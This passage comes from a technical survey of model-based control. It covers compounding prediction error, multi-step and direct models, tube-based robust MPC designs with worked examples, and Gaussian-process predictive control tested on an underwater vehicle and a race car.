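The model trains on true states, but during a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong predictions as inputs. As these errors carry the rollout further from the recorded states, there is less reason to expect the one-step error to stay within the limit that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* requires. The Δ in the bound then grows along with the sum. In *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model*, Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem in which a controller that is still learning may steer the real system into states where the model has no data.

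Unfamiliar actions have a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained a model of the humanoid on data from a mostly expert controller and then tested it on random actions. At 100 steps, its error was 0.61, compared with 0.27 on actions like those in its training data.

A planner makes prediction error worse because it searches for plans with a low predicted cost, and a predicted cost can be low because the model is wrong. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this *model exploitation*. Suppose 500 candidate plans would all really cost 10, and the model misjudges each cost independently with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will then be about 7. With 50 candidates it would be about 7.8, so searching more plans makes the predicted cost of the chosen plan less accurate. A feedback law alone does not correct this, because it keeps the system near the chosen plan even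 if that plan is poor.

### Short rollouts and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop the rollout before the error becomes large. In the unstable example with fixed actions, cutting the horizon from 10 steps to 5 makes the final tube more than two thirds narrower. But *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two algorithms with one-step models performed clearly worse even when the simulated horizon grew only from 1 step to 5. A planner with a short horizon also misses later consequences, unless it has a terminal safe set or some other estimate of what follows.

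An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different starting weights or samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so a planner can avoid plans for which the predictions differ widely, or build a tube from them. This makes model exploitation harder, although networks trained on similar data can make the same errors. Averaging the predictions is less useful. When Lambert and colleagues did this, accuracy improved on some systems but not others.

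*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists ensembles and conservative horizons among the useful remedies for compounding error, but concludes that no existing remedy eliminates it.

### Training on longer predictions

A one-step loss weights every transition equally, but errors at different steps affect the final prediction by different amounts. With a growth factor of 1.2, an error in the first of 20 steps affects the result 32 times as much as an equal error in the last. A multi-step loss compares the end of a rollout, or all of it, with the recorded trajectory, so training puts more weight on the errors that grow. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) similarly argues for training on the open-loop predictions that a planner will use.

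The disadvantage is that training must trace the effect of each network weight through the whole rollout, which takes more memory and becomes unstable over long horizons. A direct multi-step model avoids this by predicting the final state in a single pass from the starting state and the whole action sequence. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early version. Li and colleagues built one for horizons of up to 100 steps and compared it with a recurrent model, which processes the actions one after another. The table gives the mean squared errors on the humanoid, in normalised units.

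| Steps ahead | Recurrent, trained on up to 3 steps | Recurrent, trained on up to 100 steps | Direct, trained on up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement came from training on longer predictions, since the recurrent model gained nearly as much as the direct one. Both were less accurate at one-step prediction, which matters for a controller that replans at every step. Li and colleagues did not test either model in a controller.

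Direct prediction does not feed errors back into the model, but Li and colleagues say it "relocates" the difficulty, because the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) likewise describes direct prediction as only a partial solution to compounding error.

### A separate uncertainty model for each step

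*Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri, 2026) applies direct prediction to uncertainty. Its planner uses a simple model of the car, and a separate Gaussian process (GP) for each step of the horizon predicts how far the real car will deviate from the model's prediction. Each GP's inputs are the current state, the speed and the planned steering up to its step. The more common method fits one GP to one-step errors and carries its variance forward through the dynamics.

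The first comparison of the methods used a simulated inverted pendulum over eight steps of 0.1 seconds. The pendulum's length could differ by 10% from the assumed value, and the measurements were noisy.

| | One GP, carried forward | One GP per step |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread of the angle, relative to the true spread | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| Predicted spread of the angular rate, relative to the true spread | 16.4 | 1.23 |
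| Squared error of the mean angle, relative to the true variance | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The narrower forecasts were still wide enough. Bands of two standard deviations contained 95.9% of the outcomes, close to the intended 95%.

Carrying a one-step variance forward made the forecast far too wide here, but too narrow in the example of Hewing and colleagues. Measurement noise may partly explain the excess width, since it appears in every one-step error but does not affect the pendulum's motion.

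In a simulated lane change with little free space, the method that carries the variance forward could no longer find a feasible plan after 1.5 seconds. Its uncertainty margin for three steps ahead was larger than the safe region. With one GP per step, the controller completed the manoeuvre.

This accuracy depends on knowing roughly which plans to expect. Covering every steering sequence would take far too much data, so Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri trained on smooth lane changes of two widths, at four speeds and with three durations. An emergency swerve would fall outside that data. The forecasts are also for fixed steering inputs, so they remove false uncertainty but don't reduce the real spread. For example, the tilt of a one-metre pendulum that starts at rest close to upright grows about sixfold in 0.8 seconds, and an accurate open-loop forecast has to include that growth.

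### How far a better model can take a plan

Suppose the planner for the unstable system x(next) = 1.2x + u + w has a tolerance of 1 for deviations. With fixed actions and one-step errors of up to 0.1, the tube stays within that tolerance for 6 steps. If w is entirely model error, a model ten times as accurate extends this to 16 steps, and one a hundred times as accurate to 29. Feedback with K = −0.7 keeps the tube within the tolerance over any horizon, even with the original model. In the stable system with a factor of 0.9, a model ten times as accurate lowers the limiting value of the half-width from 1.0 to 0.1, and the planner may not need feedback.

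Even a perfect direct model would not remove the instability. In the unstable system, an error of 0.01 in the measured starting state grows to 0.38 after 20 steps of fixed actions. A direct model that takes a list of actions also cannot account for a rule that chooses actions in response to the states along the way. For that, it would have to predict the result of running a controller instead. Lambert and colleagues mention an earlier model of this kind, which works only for controllers with an explicit formula.

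The quadrotor tests of Rao and colleagues show how much feedback can make up for a poor model. In open-loop prediction, their model's average position error was 1.43 metres, compared with 8.80 metres for the direct state predictor. Most of that improvement came from the equations of motion, without which their model's error was 5.56 metres. The sixfold difference shrank in outdoor flights, where the tracking error was 0.24 metres with their model and 0.39 with the direct predictor on a circle, and 0.45 and 0.61 on the fastest course. Both controllers planned only 0.75 seconds ahead and kept replanning from the measured state, so prediction errors had little time to build up.

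## Tube-based predictive control of a linear system

If a linear model's error has a known bound, engineers can calculate the tube before the system runs and prove that the controller will never violate a constraint. The best-known controllers of this kind date from 2001 to 2005, and later methods for learned and nonlinear models reuse much of their structure.

### From policies to tubes

Bertsekas and Rhodes calculated tubes of reachable states in 1971, but researchers in predictive control adopted the idea only after they began to plan over feedback policies in the 1990s. In 1998, Scokaert and Mayne published a min-max controller that planned a separate response to each possible sequence of disturbances, so the optimisation problem grew exponentially with the horizon. The same year, Rossiter, Kouvaritakis and Rice proposed fixing a gain K and optimising only the part of the action added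 to Kx.

Two groups turned this form into robust controllers in 2001. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa started each nominal trajectory at the measured state and tightened the limits further at each predicted step. Mayne and Langson used a tube of constant width and let the nominal trajectory continue from its own previous prediction. Langson, Chryssochoos, Raković and Mayne set out a general tube framework in 2004. In 2005, Mayne, Seron and Raković kept the constant width but let the optimiser choose where each nominal trajectory starts. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes the Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa design and the 2005 design as the two most widely used.

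### The 2005 scheme

The scheme assumes a linear model, x(next) = Ax + Bu + w, in which w always lies in a known bounded set W. The engineer prepares four things in advance:

1. A gain K that makes A + BK stable, often the LQR gain.
2. A *robust positively invariant set* S for the deviation e = x − z. If e is in S, then (A + BK)e + w is also in S, for every w in W.
3. Tightened limits. The nominal state z must satisfy the original limits after the addition of any e in S, and the nominal action v must do so after the addition of any Ke.
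4. A terminal safe set for the nominal state, with a backup law that keeps it there within the tightened limits.

At every time step, the controller then does two things:

1. It measures x and chooses a nominal starting point z₀ and a list of nominal actions. The deviation x − z₀ must lie in S, the nominal trajectory must respect the tightened limits, and it must end in the terminal safe set.
2. It applies u = v₀ + K(x − z₀).

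The cost depends only on the nominal trajectory, so the optimiser solves nearly the same quadratic program as in ordinary MPC, with z₀ as an extra unknown. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, describe the increase in complexity as marginal.

The smallest S contains every deviation that disturbances could build up from zero, however long they act. In the worked example, with a growth factor of 0.5 and errors of up to 0.1, it is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. With several state variables, it is the sum of infinitely many sets, W, (A + BK)W, (A + BK)²W and so on. Engineers usually replace it with a slightly larger set that needs only finitely many terms. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) gives the underlying result that, after some number of steps r, (A + BK)^r shrinks W to fit inside ρW for some ρ below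 1. The sum of the first r terms, scaled by 1/(1 − ρ), is then invariant.

### A double integrator

Raković and Mayne tested a variant of the scheme on a double integrator in which the action changes both the position and the velocity. A disturbance of up to 0.5 shifts each at every step. The position must stay below 1.85, the velocity below 2, and the action between −2.4 and 2.4. The target is zero position and zero velocity, and the horizon is 21 steps.

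The LQR gain for their cost is about −0.42 for position and −0.82 for velocity. The table gives the half-widths of the error set under this gain and under fixed actions (K = 0).

| Steps ahead | Position, K = 0 | Velocity, K = 0 | Position, LQR gain | Velocity, LQR gain | Action reserved, LQR gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
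| 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 115.5 | 10.5 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With fixed actions, the position could be off by 3 after three steps, but the target is only 1.85 from the limit. No plan could then bring the nominal state to the target and still guarantee the constraints. At step 21, the nominal position would have to be at least 113.65 below the target to guarantee them. With feedback, a single set covers the error at every step, and it fits inside the limits.

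With one term (r = 1), the approximation of S has half-widths of 2.05, which exceed both state limits, so the planner would again be unable to reach the target safely. With five terms (r = 5), the half-widths are 1.23 and 1.20, close to the exact values.

Raković and Mayne did not use the LQR gain for the corrections inside the tube. They optimised how the controller should respond to a disturbance over the following steps, which gave a piecewise affine law, meaning one that uses different affine formulas in different regions. The published solution cancels the effect of each disturbance completely after four steps. It leaves more room for the plan than the LQR gain does:

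| | Original upper limit | Limit on the plan, LQR gain | Limit on the plan, optimised law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.925 |
| Velocity | 2 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Action | 2.4 | 1.41 | 1.52 |

The optimised law narrows the tube and needs less control action, so a gain that is optimal for the control cost can be a poor choice for the tube. Raković and Mayne still used the LQR gain for the nominal trajectory inside the terminal safe set. The scheme allows this because one law brings the nominal trajectory to the target and a separate law corrects deviations from it.

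### Why a feasible plan always remains

A controller that replans at every step could find a safe plan at one step and none at the next. The scheme guarantees that this cannot happen, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

Suppose the controller has a feasible plan with nominal states z₀ to z_N. After it applies the first action, the real state satisfies

x(next) − z₁ = (A + BK)(x − z₀) + w

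Since x − z₀ was in S and S is invariant, x(next) − z₁ is also in S, so the next plan can start from z₁. The old plan's remaining states and actions still satisfy the tightened limits, because those limits are the same at every step. The remaining plan is one action short, and the backup law supplies the missing action while keeping the nominal state in the terminal safe set. The controller therefore has at least one feasible plan, whichever disturbance occurred, and the optimiser will find one at least as good.

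The same shifted plan shows that the state converges. It drops the first step of the old plan and adds a new step at the end. The engineer chooses a terminal cost that decreases under the backup law by at least the cost of the new step, so the optimal cost falls at each time step by at least the cost of z₀ and v₀. Since the cost cannot become negative, z₀ must approach the target. The real state is always within S of z₀, so it approaches the set S around the target. Raković and Mayne prove that it does so exponentially fast. Inside S, the optimal z₀ and v₀ are both zero, so only the correction acts.

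The controller cannot guarantee that the state will settle at the target, because new disturbances keep pushing it away. In the double integrator with the LQR gain, the guarantee allows a position error of up to 1.19 indefinitely.

Because the system is linear, the nominal action drops out of the error equation, so one S works for every plan. S is bounded because A + BK is stable. The controller has to know x exactly to check that x − z₀ is in S, and the terminal safe set is needed only for the last action of the shifted plan. The limits must also leave room for S. If the disturbances in the double integrator were 2.5 times as large, the LQR corrections alone could require an action of 2.47, more than the actuator can deliver.

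The bound on w is the hardest assumption to justify with a learned model, because test data show the error only at recorded states and actions. A single error above this bound can put x(next) − z₁ outside S, and the proof then no longer guarantees that the controller will find another plan.

### Starting the plan at the measured state

The 2001 design of Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa gives a similar guarantee but starts its nominal trajectory at the measured state, so the tube has no width at first and grows towards S. After a disturbance w, the next plan starts from a state the old plan did not predict, but the controller can repair the old plan by adding K(A + BK)^k w to the action k steps ahead. The repaired actions always satisfy their limits, because each is now one step closer to the present, where the limits are looser by enough to allow for the repair.

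Zanon and Gros (2021), in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*, compare this design with the 2005 scheme on an example from the 2001 paper. The system is unstable, with growth factors of 1.1 and 1.3, and disturbances of up to 0.1 act on each of its two states. The second state must stay between −2 and 2 and the action between −1 and 1. With their LQR gain, the 2005 scheme reserves 0.34 of the action for corrections, so the plan can use at most 0.66 at every step. The 2001 design lets the plan use up to 1.00 at the first step, 0.82 at the second, 0.75 at the third and 0.71 at the fourth.

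Because of this difference, the controllers acted differently from a starting state of (−0.34, 1.32). The 2001 design applied the full action of −1. The 2005 scheme could apply −1 only if the plan used its whole allowance and the correction used the whole reserve in the same direction, and no feasible plan from this state did so. Zanon and Gros prove that the 2001 design has a feasible plan from every state where the 2005 scheme has one, but the reverse is not always true. When the tightened limits do not restrict the plans, both controllers apply the same action.

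The advantage of the 2005 scheme was its simpler stability proof. The 2001 paper showed that the state converges to the smallest invariant set, but did not prove stability, which also requires that a state starting near the set stays near it. Later work proved stability, and Zanon and Gros added a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that decreases until the state reaches the set.

In *Tube MPC with Time-Varying Cross-Sections*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine the two designs by splitting the predicted deviation into two parts. The first comes from the gap between the measured state and z₀, which is known exactly, so the controller can predict how the feedback will remove it. The second comes from future disturbances, and only this part needs a tube. The optimiser can therefore choose z₀ freely without requiring a full-width tube from the start. The resulting controller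 is feasible from the same states as the 2001 design and has the exponential stability of the 2005 scheme.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator from the paper by Mayne, Seron and Raković, with different state limits and a horizon of 10. Starting from (48.5, −8.4), the state took 11 steps to reach the region where the fixed gain alone is safe, and one more to reach the smallest invariant set. In 1,000 simulated runs from another initial state, the planner's average objective function value fell faster than with either constant-width design.

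Computing S explicitly becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. *The Implicit Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (Raković, 2023) reformulates the constant-width scheme to work without constructing S. Wang and colleagues use the same idea, calculating only how far the set extends in the direction of each constraint. For a simulated aircraft with ten state variables and four actions, preparation took less than 0.56 seconds. Each plan then took 0.08 seconds on average, well within the 0.5-second time step.

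### When the error depends on the plan

All these designs use one set W, which has to contain the largest error that can occur anywhere. If the model is accurate near the target and poor far away, the controller plans near the target as though the model were poor there too.

*Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Periodic Operation* (2025) gives an example of how large this loss can be. The system is a double integrator in which the action changes only the velocity. An unknown factor between 0.95 and 1.05 multiplies the whole predicted next state, and an outside disturbance adds up to 0.1 to the velocity. The position must stay between −8 and 3, the velocity between −1.5 and 4, and the action between −1 and 1.

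If the predicted state can lie anywhere within these limits, the 5% error can reach 0.4 in position and 0.2 in velocity. A constant W therefore has to allow 0.4 and, with the outside disturbance, 0.3. At the target, the prediction is zero, so the 5% error disappears and only the 0.1 remains. The gains of −0.25 and −1 from the worked example give these half-widths:

| | W for the whole region | Outside disturbance only |
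|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Velocity | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Action reserved | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With the constant W, the nominal position can be at most 0.2 above the target, although the real limit is 3. The second column is slightly too narrow because the 5% error also applies to the deviations, but most of the difference comes from errors that can't occur near the target.

A planner can avoid this by making the tube's width part of the plan. With a *homothetic tube*, the planner keeps the shape fixed but can scale it at every step, so the tube can be wide where the model is poor and narrow where it is accurate. With an *elastic tube*, the planner can also move the faces of the set separately. The quadrotor planner of Köhler and colleagues used a tube whose size depended on the plan.

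The engineer still has to choose the shape well. *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis* (2019) tested a tube planner with two shapes on another double integrator. With a unit set, the predictions diverged and the planner found no solution for horizons longer than seven steps, but with an invariant set it still worked over long horizons. Optimising the gain as well can reduce the dependence on the choice of shape, but it makes the optimisation problem larger.

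Plan-dependent tubes also complicate the feasibility proof. With a constant S, the old plan's tightened limits apply unchanged at the next step. When the width depends on the plan, the proof must also show that the shifted plan produces a tube no wider than before. The terminal safe set must then limit the tube's width as well as the nominal state.

### Contraction-based tubes for nonlinear models

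In a nonlinear system, A and B change along the trajectory, so a single K and a single S may not work everywhere. A *control contraction metric* replaces them with a gain K(x) and a measure of distance M(x) that can both vary with the state. Under this gain, the distance between neighbouring trajectories, as measured by M(x), must shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step. A feedback law that meets this condition can track any feasible nominal trajectory.

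Higuchi and Sato (2026), in *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds*, apply this to a learned model whose error bound shrinks near the target. The model first extends the list of state variables with chosen nonlinear functions of them. The dynamics of this longer list are nearly *bilinear*, meaning linear in the list when the action is fixed and in the action when the list is fixed. Fitting the model then requires only least squares.

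A rollout of such a model can reach a list that no real state could produce. If the list contains x and x², for example, the model might predict 0.5 and 0.3 after one step, although 0.5² is 0.25. The error bound holds only for lists that come from real states, so it doesn't apply to the next prediction. Higuchi and Sato solve this by keeping only the predicted state variables after each step and recalculating the rest of the list from them.

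The one-step error is then at most c_x times the size of the list plus c_u times the size of the action. The nonlinear functions are zero at the target, so this bound is zero there too. The tube's radius δ follows a recursion like those in the worked example:

δ(next) = √(1 − ρ_c) δ + √α₂ (c_x‖Φ(z)‖ + c_u‖v‖)

Here ρ_c sets how fast trajectories contract, and Φ(z) is the list for the nominal state without its constant entry. The constant α₂ is an upper bound on M, which converts ordinary distance into the measure that the tube uses.

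Suppose the contraction factor is 0.5 and the error is 0.1 times the nominal state's distance from the target. If the plan starts at distance 1 and halves it at every step, the radius over the first five steps is 0.1, 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.031, and it then falls towards zero. With a constant error of 0.1, the radius would instead grow towards 0.2. Higuchi and Sato point out that an earlier controller with a constant bound can be left with no allowed states as the horizon gets longer.

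The correction generalises the affine law. The controller finds the shortest path from z to x, as measured by M, and integrates K(x) along it. If M and K are constant, the path is a straight line and the control input is v + K(x − z). For each constraint, the planner reserves a margin proportional to δ, which also works for curved constraints such as avoiding a round obstacle. The planner also adds a penalty on δ² to the objective, so that the tube shrinks along with the nominal trajectory.

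Higuchi and Sato prove that the real state satisfies the constraints at every sampling instant, that the controller always has a feasible plan once it has found one, and that the state converges exponentially to the target itself. These guarantees do not require the optimiser to find the best plan, which can be very hard to do for a nonlinear model. In simulations of an inverted pendulum, the controller achieved a lower cost than earlier controllers that used the same type of model.

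Convergence to the target depends on there being no outside disturbances. With gusts of wind, the error would no longer vanish at the target, and the state could again be guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of it.

The error bound holds with a chosen probability over the random selection of training data. It requires the part of the dynamics that the chosen functions cannot represent to be proportional to the state and action. More data reduces the error in the model's estimated coefficients but does not reduce this unrepresented part.

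The engineer must also find M and K that produce contraction for every allowed state and action and every model error within the bound. This requirement plays the same role as the containment condition in the worked example. If c_x and c_u are too large, there may be no such M and K, even though the error is zero at the target.

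## An underwater vehicle and a race car with Gaussian process models

The tubes in the last section require an error bound before the controller runs. A Gaussian process (GP) instead estimates the model's error from data, separately for each state and action. In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) built a predictive controller on such estimates and tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real miniature race car. The underwater vehicle's planner includes a feedback law in its predictions, while the car's planner predicts with fixed actions.

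### A known model with a learned correction

Both controllers use a model of the form

x(next) = f(x, u) + B_d(g(x, u) + w)

The function f is a nominal model, which engineers derive from physics or fit around one operating point. The function g is the part of the dynamics that f leaves out, w is random noise, and the matrix B_d determines which state variables g and w affect. To get training data for g, Hewing and colleagues subtract the nominal prediction from each measured next state. The GP's *kernel* sets how closely the values of g at two inputs should agree, based on the distance between those inputs. The GP's variance is therefore small near recorded inputs and larger far from them.

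Splitting the model into a nominal part and a GP correction keeps the learning problem small. A car's position follows from its velocity regardless of the tyre forces, so the race car's GP corrects only the forward, sideways and turning velocities. The nominal model also lets engineers choose a feedback gain before they have any data.

### How the mean and covariance pass from step to step

The planner represents each predicted state by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each state variable and the extent to which the variables vary together. The feedback law is u = v + K(x − μ), with the mean in place of the nominal state z. The action depends on the uncertain future state, so it is uncertain too. Its covariance is KΣKᵀ and its covariance with the state is ΣKᵀ, both of which are zero when K = 0.

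The model error also varies with the state and the action. With a single state variable of variance s², let λ = a + bK be the growth factor under the nominal model. Let m be the change in the GP's mean per unit of deviation, including the effect of the corrected action. To first order, the next variance is

s²(next) = λ²s² + 2λms² + m²s² + σ² = (λ + m)²s² + σ²

where σ² is the GP's own variance at the planned point plus the variance of the noise. The term 2λms² comes from the covariance of the model error with the state and action. With it, the growth factor becomes λ + m, which is the factor for the corrected model.

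If λ is 1 and m is −0.2, as might happen if the GP has learned some friction, the standard deviation after ten steps is 1.7σ. A planner that evaluates the GP only at the mean drops both terms containing m and predicts 3.2σ. If m is +0.2 instead, this shortcut still predicts 3.2σ, but the correct figure is 9.2σ. When Hewing and colleagues tried the shortcut on a one-step prediction, it was very conservative, and they warn that a covariance of the opposite sign would make it overconfident. They used the first-order formula for both the vehicle and the car. A third method, *exact moment matching*, computes the exact mean and covariance of the GP's output for some kernels, provided the input is Gaussian. It gave results similar to the first-order formula's.

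The planner uses these variances to tighten its *chance constraints*, the limits that stochastic MPC must satisfy with a specified probability. If the state is Gaussian, a margin of two standard deviations leaves a 2.28% chance of violation. The GP's variance depends on the planned states and actions, so margins can be smaller where there is plenty of recorded data.

The 2.28% applies to one limit at one step. If a plan followed the tightened limit for 35 steps, and violations at different steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be 55%. The actual chance is usually lower, because plans seldom stay at a limit for so long and violations at neighbouring steps tend to coincide.

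### One system simulated both ways

Hewing and colleagues illustrate the effect of feedback with a double integrator subject to friction that grows with the square of the speed. They computed a sequence of actions with an LQR and applied it unchanged in repeated simulations, each with different noise. They then repeated the simulations, using the LQR law to compute each action from the current state. The trajectories spread rapidly under the fixed sequence but stayed much closer together under feedback.

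This is the paper's only comparison that varies the feedback alone. It compares simulated runs rather than a planner's forecasts, but a forecast has to cover the spread of the runs it describes.

Choosing the feedback gain K is harder when the system is strongly nonlinear. Hewing and colleagues suggest linearising the model around the previous plan and computing an LQR gain for each step. If the nonlinearity is mild, or itself stabilises the system, one fixed gain may be enough.

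### The underwater vehicle

The vehicle steers up and down with a stern rudder, which can turn 20 degrees either way. Its pitch has to follow a reference that rises from 0 to 30 degrees, returns to 0 and then rises to 45. The pitch must never fall more than 10 degrees below the reference. The planner uses a linear nominal model and a GP for the friction of the water. The GP starts with no data about this friction. Every five steps, the controller adds a new data point and discards the oldest of its 30.

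Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the horizon is 35 steps. The linear model has four modes, which multiply deviations by 1.1, 1.03, 1 and 0.727 at each step. (The paper's list of state variables has only three entries, so it presumably omits one.) With fixed actions, a deviation in the fastest-growing mode would grow by a factor of 1.1^35, or about 28, over the horizon. Errors also enter at every later step. If these errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the forecast's standard deviation in that mode reaches 61σ by the end of the horizon.

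If the pitch followed only the fastest mode, a margin of two standard deviations would use up the whole 10 degrees once σ reached 0.08 degrees. If feedback lowered the growth factor to 0.9, σ could reach 2.2 degrees before that happened. Hewing and colleagues used the same LQR gain, computed from the nominal model, at every predicted step. Each new plan starts at the measured state, so the gain affects the vehicle only through the forecast.

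Before the first rise in pitch, the GP had no data from the states the vehicle was about to enter. The planner therefore kept a safety margin from the pitch limit near the end of the horizon. Ordinary linear MPC with the same cost function broke the pitch limit during two reference changes. Its penalty was strong enough to keep the predicted pitch within the limit whenever possible, but its predictions left out the friction. The paper reports no violations by the cautious controller.

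Linear MPC had neither the friction correction nor the safety margins, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Hewing and colleagues did not run the cautious controller with K = 0 on the vehicle. The case for feedback in this example rests on the growth factors, which would make a 35-step forecast with fixed actions very wide.

### The race car

The controller must drive the car round a track as fast as possible without leaving it. It chooses the motor power and steering angle every 20 milliseconds and plans 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead. It reduces the permitted distance from the centreline by one standard deviation of the predicted position, measured in the direction of greatest uncertainty. This is a thin margin, since a one-standard-deviation ellipse contains only 39% of a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

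The planner sets K to zero and applies the margin only to the first 20 steps. For the last 10, it requires only the mean to stay on the track. Hewing and colleagues made this change to reduce conservatism, which suggests that the forecast became wide enough towards the end to make the planner too cautious.

They first drove 20 laps with the nominal model alone and no safety margins. The model's parameters were poorly tuned, and the car had several small collisions with the edge of the track. They then trained the GP on 325 data points from these laps and drove 20 more.

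| | Nominal controller | Controller with GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Average computing time per plan | 18.2 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car drove more consistently with the GP and was almost 7% faster on average. The nominal controller reached higher top speeds but often had trouble braking for slow corners.

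Fixed actions in the forecast did little harm here, partly because the horizon was short. If the car's velocity picks up an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second at each step, and these errors neither grow nor fade, the standard deviation of the position is 2 centimetres after 20 steps and 3.7 centimetres after 30. Dropping the margin after step 20 thus cuts its maximum width by nearly half. A skidding car could stray faster, but the controller measures the state and replans 20 times before the car reaches a point that was 20 steps ahead. These corrections keep the real car near the track's centreline or racing line even though the forecast ignores them.

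The faster laps do not show that leaving out feedback was harmless, because both controllers predicted with fixed actions. They differed in the accuracy of their models, their safety margins and how often they finished planning on time. A suitable K might have narrowed the margins and allowed still faster laps, or kept the margins usable over all 30 steps, but Hewing and colleagues did not test one.

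The controller needed further shortcuts to meet the 20-millisecond deadline. It summarised the GP with ten points placed along the previous plan, and it computed the variances along that plan before optimising. The margins were therefore fixed during optimisation, so the optimiser could not shrink them by moving the new plan towards states where the GP's predictions were less uncertain.

### Where the Gaussian forecast goes wrong

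The GP's prediction is Gaussian only when its input is known exactly. The input is known at the first step, but the second step starts from an uncertain state, and a nonlinear function generally turns a Gaussian distribution into another shape. Scampicchio and colleagues show an example in which the output has two peaks. All three Gaussian approximations they tried gave the right mean, but none could represent the peaks. The linearised version overestimated the spread in this example, and they note that it can also underestimate it. A chance constraint depends on the tails of the distribution, so a wrong shape can matter even if the mean and variance are right.

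The covariance formula also treats the model errors at different steps as independent, although g is one fixed function. As the worked example showed, errors that repeat can accumulate far beyond the spread the formula predicts. The covariance between the state and the GP's prediction does not correct this, because it describes how g varies with the state and omits the correlation between errors at successive steps.

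In *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences on a simulated pendulum. They trained a GP on 45 data points, with no nominal model, and predicted 31 steps of 0.015 seconds under one fixed action sequence. For reference, they simulated 200,000 functions drawn from the GP. The cautious method's forecast was much narrower than the spread of these simulations, while the forecast from a worst-case method that encloses the state in a growing ellipsoid was much wider.

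The race car's forecast may therefore have contained two opposing errors. Ignoring feedback makes a forecast too wide, while treating a repeated error as independent at each step tends to make it too narrow. It is not possible to tell from the lap times whether these errors cancelled out.

### What a planner can guarantee with a GP

Hewing and colleagues chose approximations that take little computation, giving up strict guarantees. Their planner has no terminal safe set, so it cannot guarantee recursive feasibility. The underwater vehicle also learns during operation, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that a changing model can undermine such guarantees even where they exist.

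Some designers cut off the tails of the Gaussian distribution and assume that the error always lies within the remaining bounded set, which lets them use robust MPC methods. Bonzanini, Paulson and Mesbah do this with the same kind of model in *Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control under State- and Input-dependent Uncertainty*. They include feedback in the prediction through a branching tree of scenarios instead of an affine law. The branches spread further apart where the GP's uncertainty is larger. Because the tree covers only a finite number of scenarios, they add a safety check that replaces any action that could take the system out of a safe set. The safety proof assumes that every error falls within the GP's confidence region, but they acknowledge that this does not formally hold for a GP. The tree also draws each error independently, given the current state and action.

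According to Scampicchio and colleagues, a bounded set of this kind is reliable for one step but cannot guarantee a chosen probability of safety over a whole run. This guarantee requires a region that contains the entire function g with probability p. A controller that is safe for every function in the region is then safe at all times with probability at least p. Such a region is hard to find because the known formulas depend on constants that are difficult to determine, and they often give regions too large for practical use.

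According to Scampicchio and colleagues, the most common formulation carries a mean and covariance forward, treats successive errors as independent, and optimises a sequence of actions instead of a policy. The race car is more typical in this respect than the underwater vehicle. Many applications also ignore the covariance when applying the limits, and apply them only to the mean.

### Simulating one function at a time

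A planner can avoid the independence assumption with the sampling method from the worked example, which treats each drawn value as data so that a whole rollout follows one function. Sampling one step at a time is slow, so in the 2024 paper, Prajapat and colleagues build the sampling into the optimiser, which starts from a guess at the whole trajectory and improves it repeatedly. At each iteration, it draws values and slopes for all the predicted steps in parallel, consistent with those from earlier iterations. Once the optimiser converges, each trajectory is an exact simulation of one function. On the pendulum, the spread of 20 functions came close to that of the 200,000.

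All 20 functions share a single action sequence, because it is not known which of them is closest to the truth. The plan must satisfy the constraints for every function, and their trajectories can still diverge because the actions are fixed. Sampling therefore makes the open-loop forecast more accurate but does not remove the growth in uncertainty that feedback would prevent.

In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with 60-millisecond time steps, a car planned 16 steps ahead with 20 functions and avoided the other vehicles. One optimiser iteration took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The demonstration used two iterations per step, which took 64 milliseconds, slightly longer than the time step.

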